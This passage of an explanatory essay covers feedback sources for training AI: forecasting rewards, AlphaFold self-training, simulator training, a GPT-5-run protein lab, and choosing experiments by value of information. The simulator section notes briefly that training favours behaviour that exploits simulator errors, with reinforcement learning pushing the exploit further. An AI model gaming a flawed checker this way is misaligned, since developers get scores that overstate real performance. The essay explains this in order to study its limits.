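This training raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 31.3% to 39.4% on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA and from 20.6% to 27.2% on AIME 2024. The baseline is the same model after brief training in following instructions. The mathematics training also used curated questions and answers, so the AIME gain didn't come from unlabelled text alone. The method rewards the model for predicting what people wrote, so predicting an incorrect report earns the same reward as predicting a correct one. It also needs an existing sentence to hide, so it can't train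 the model on the results of a drug nobody has tested.

Rewards can also come from events that haven't happened yet when the model makes its prediction. Suppose a model gives an event a probability *p*. Once the outcome *o* is known (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), the Brier score is

(*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the model really believes the chance is 80%, it gets the best average score by answering 80%, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

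Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B this way on past events, showing it only information from before each outcome. Its Brier score improved by 27%, and it beat a model from the same family with seven times as many weights. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also had the model search for its own evidence, using more than 2,100 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. During training, its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt, and its stated probabilities became more accurate. It roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 (0.254 to 0.256 on a version of the Brier score) at about a twentieth of the running cost.

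These labels require no annotators or laboratories, but they become available only after the events happen. They also cover only events that would happen anyway, so a model can learn to forecast the results of trials that companies have decided to run, but not of trials that nobody plans to run.

### Measured structures and predicted ones

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known case in which self-training extended a set of measurements. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and determining one shape by experiment can take months or years. When Jumper and colleagues described AlphaFold 2 in 2021, experimenters had determined the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins, while biologists knew the amino acid sequences of billions.

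The researchers first trained a network on the measured structures. They used it to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences and kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking three quarters of its examples from these predictions and one quarter from the measured structures. When tested on experimentally determined structures, the new network was more accurate than one trained only on measurements. The researchers describe the improvement as considerable, although the network trained only on measurements was already very good.

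The sequences are measurements too, because biologists read them from real organisms, so the model isn't learning only from its own answers. For each protein, the network also takes related sequences from other species as input. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. The first network could use this evidence to predict a structure well. The second was trained to predict the same structure from a cropped protein or fewer related sequences, so it had to learn to do more with less evidence.

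Self-training of this kind can't correct a confident mistake. If the first network predicts the wrong structure for a type of protein with high confidence, that prediction becomes a training label for the second, and only the measured structures can help correct the error. The researchers went through these steps only once, so the result doesn't show that a fourth or fifth network would keep improving.

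### Training in a simulator

A simulator is a checker, but developers who use one often want a machine that works in the real world. Training favours any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that does so only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 ways for a robot to grip a cup, and each would really work half the time. The simulator's estimates have random errors, typically about 10 percentage points. The grip with the highest estimate will then appear to work about 82% of the time, though it is no better than the others. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it can keep adjusting the grip to exploit the same error further.

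One remedy is to vary the simulator during training. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a program to turn a block in a robot hand to one requested position after another, up to 50 in a row. Friction, weight, delay and other quantities differed slightly in each simulated attempt, so a trick that relied on one exact value would usually fail. The median number of successes in a row was 50 in simulation and 13 on the real hand. Without the variation, the median on the real hand was zero. The variation increased the practice needed from about three simulated years to about a hundred.

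Developers needed tests on the real hand to discover that a result of 50 in simulation corresponded to 13 in reality. Varying the simulation's settings also protects only against the kinds of error the developers thought of. A simulated liver could be run with a thousand different speeds for every known enzyme and still leave out an enzyme nobody has discovered.

### A laboratory run by a language model

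Robots can now do many of the experiments that a model designs. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make protein more cheaply, using a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of living cells. GPT-5 wrote the recipes. Robots mixed four copies of each, usually left them for 20 hours, measured how much of a fluorescent test protein they contained, and sent the results back to GPT-5.

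Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 of GPT-5's mixtures. The best one cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698. These figures cover the ingredients but not the cost of finding the mixture. Four 20-microlitre copies of each mixture come to about 2.4 litres, which would cost roughly $4,000 at the price of the previous record mixture, excluding plates, robots and staff.

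The improvement wasn't all due to GPT-5 learning from its results. Before the fourth round, people improved the DNA and the cell extract and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, and it's impossible to tell how much each change contributed. The best mixtures may also be specific to the test protein. When the researchers tried to make 12 other proteins with one of these mixtures, only six came out in amounts large enough to see on a standard test.

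The study also offers a rare comparison between a judge's scores and physical results. In the first three rounds, a language model playing the part of a senior scientist scored GPT-5's designs before they were tested. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores, and costs continued to fall in two later rounds without scoring. The study wasn't designed to test the judge, but it found no clear sign that the scores helped.

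People chose the goal, the instruments and the initial list of ingredients. GPT-5 then suggested more than 20 additions. The researchers bought those that were commercially available, and several ended up in the best mixtures. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that people typically set the goal and the available tools in automated laboratories, and that a few demonstrations can't show how often rare hazards occur. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden gave their system more freedom. *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), from Chalmers, reports that the system identified its own questions about baker's yeast, suggested experiments to answer them and revised its knowledge based on the results.

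### Experiments that run on a computer

Research on AI itself needs no cells or robots. To find out whether a new neural network design works better, a system trains the network and tests it. The result follows from the program and the data, so this is feedback from a checker, though researchers usually call it an experiment. These tests are also fast and cheap. In *AlphaLab* (2026), AI systems ran research campaigns of about 50 experiments each. The language model cost $3 to $4 per experiment, and renting the hardware would have added roughly $100 to $600 per campaign.

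When each test is very cheap, running the language model can become the main expense. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a session that took 80 minutes and cost $11.44, nearly all of it for the language model. But a chemistry calculation in the same paper took almost five hours on a graphics processor, and the cost of the language model was negligible by comparison.

This may be one reason AI systems would improve faster at AI research than at medicine. But a network that does well on a standard set of photographs may still do badly on photographs from a hospital.

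### Choosing what to measure

When experiments are expensive, it pays to choose them well. The value of information is the amount by which a result is expected to improve a decision:

value of information = average value of the best choice after seeing the result − value of the best choice now

Suppose a company can develop a drug, which earns $100 million if the drug works and loses $50 million if it doesn't, or drop it and earn nothing. The drug works only if it binds strongly to its target and the liver doesn't break it down too fast. The company thinks there is a 50% chance of the first and a 90% chance of the second, and that the two are unrelated. The drug therefore has a 45% chance of working, and the average value of developing it is

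0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 50 = 17.5

With no more information, the company should develop the drug. Now suppose it can first run one of two perfectly accurate tests, a binding test or a liver test. If the binding is strong, the drug has a 90% chance of working, so developing it is worth 85. If the binding is weak, the company drops the drug and loses nothing. The liver test works in the same way.

| Test | Chance of a good result | Value after a good result | Average value | Value of information |
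|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 17.5 | – |
| Binding | 50% | 85 | 42.5 | 25 |
| Liver | 90% | 25 | 22.5 | 5 |

If each test costs $10 million, the company should test the binding and skip the liver test. A test of whether patients prefer red or blue tablets would be worth nothing here, however uncertain the answer, because the company would make the same decision either way.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a fuller rule for automated laboratories. It adds a bonus for information itself and subtracts cost and risk, each with its own weight. The bonus makes sense when the result could also help with later decisions. In the example, the binding test provides 0.76 bits of information about whether the drug works, and the liver test provides 0.09.

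A 2023 proposal for self-play with language models uses the same idea to combine reasoning with evidence. The model builds a large tree of arguments about a question, works out what follows from what, and estimates its confidence in each claim. It then checks only the uncertain premise that could most change the conclusion against an outside source, such as an expert or, for a claim about a drug, a trial. The model trains on the improved tree and repeats the process.

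The weakness of this method is that it chooses experiments using the model's own probabilities. Suppose the model has learned from a mistaken textbook that the drug is 99% certain to bind. The value of the binding test then falls from $25 million to $0.5 million by the same calculation, so the method won't choose the test that would correct the error. Spending a small part of the budget on testing claims that seem certain would help, but would sometimes waste an experiment.

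Models may also fail to use the evidence they get. *SlowLab* (2026) tests AI agents on a year of slow experiments in a growing facility with four compartments, where they can't undo anything. Three low-cost language models did clearly worse than a simple optimisation program that started from prior knowledge, though stronger models might do better. The three models ran the facility in two batches and never changed their plans in response to measurements taken during the season.

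### Fewer experiments, but still some waiting

Better reasoning can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose one of 1,000 drugs works and a laboratory can test only one at a time. Finding it by testing in random order takes about 500 tests on average. If a model can use the literature to narrow the list to eight, the average falls to 4.5. But this works only if the right drug is among the eight, and a program that kept only the top eight candidates for Raynaud's would have excluded fish oil.

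When experiments are slow, an AI agent can save more time by choosing them better than by thinking faster. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes about ten weeks of AI-run research on neural networks. The typical run took two and a half hours, and about 90% of the ten weeks was spent on training or waiting for a free computer. If the agent had done its own part instantly, the work would still have taken about nine weeks, whereas halving the number of runs might have saved four or five weeks.

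The protein study took six months, but its six 20-hour incubations add up to only five days. Better planning and more robots could speed up work like this a great deal before the chemistry became the limit. But a trial that measures five-year survival would still take five years, even if a model designed it in a minute and it needed only ten patients. Testing eight drugs side by side would take no longer than testing one, but if the choice of the second drug depends on the result of the first, the two trials take ten years.

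Doctors can get an earlier answer by measuring something else, such as whether the tumour shrinks in the first few months. A loop could learn much faster by using this as a reward. But some drugs shrink tumours without prolonging lives, and doctors can only find out whether a new kind of drug does this by following the patients for longer.
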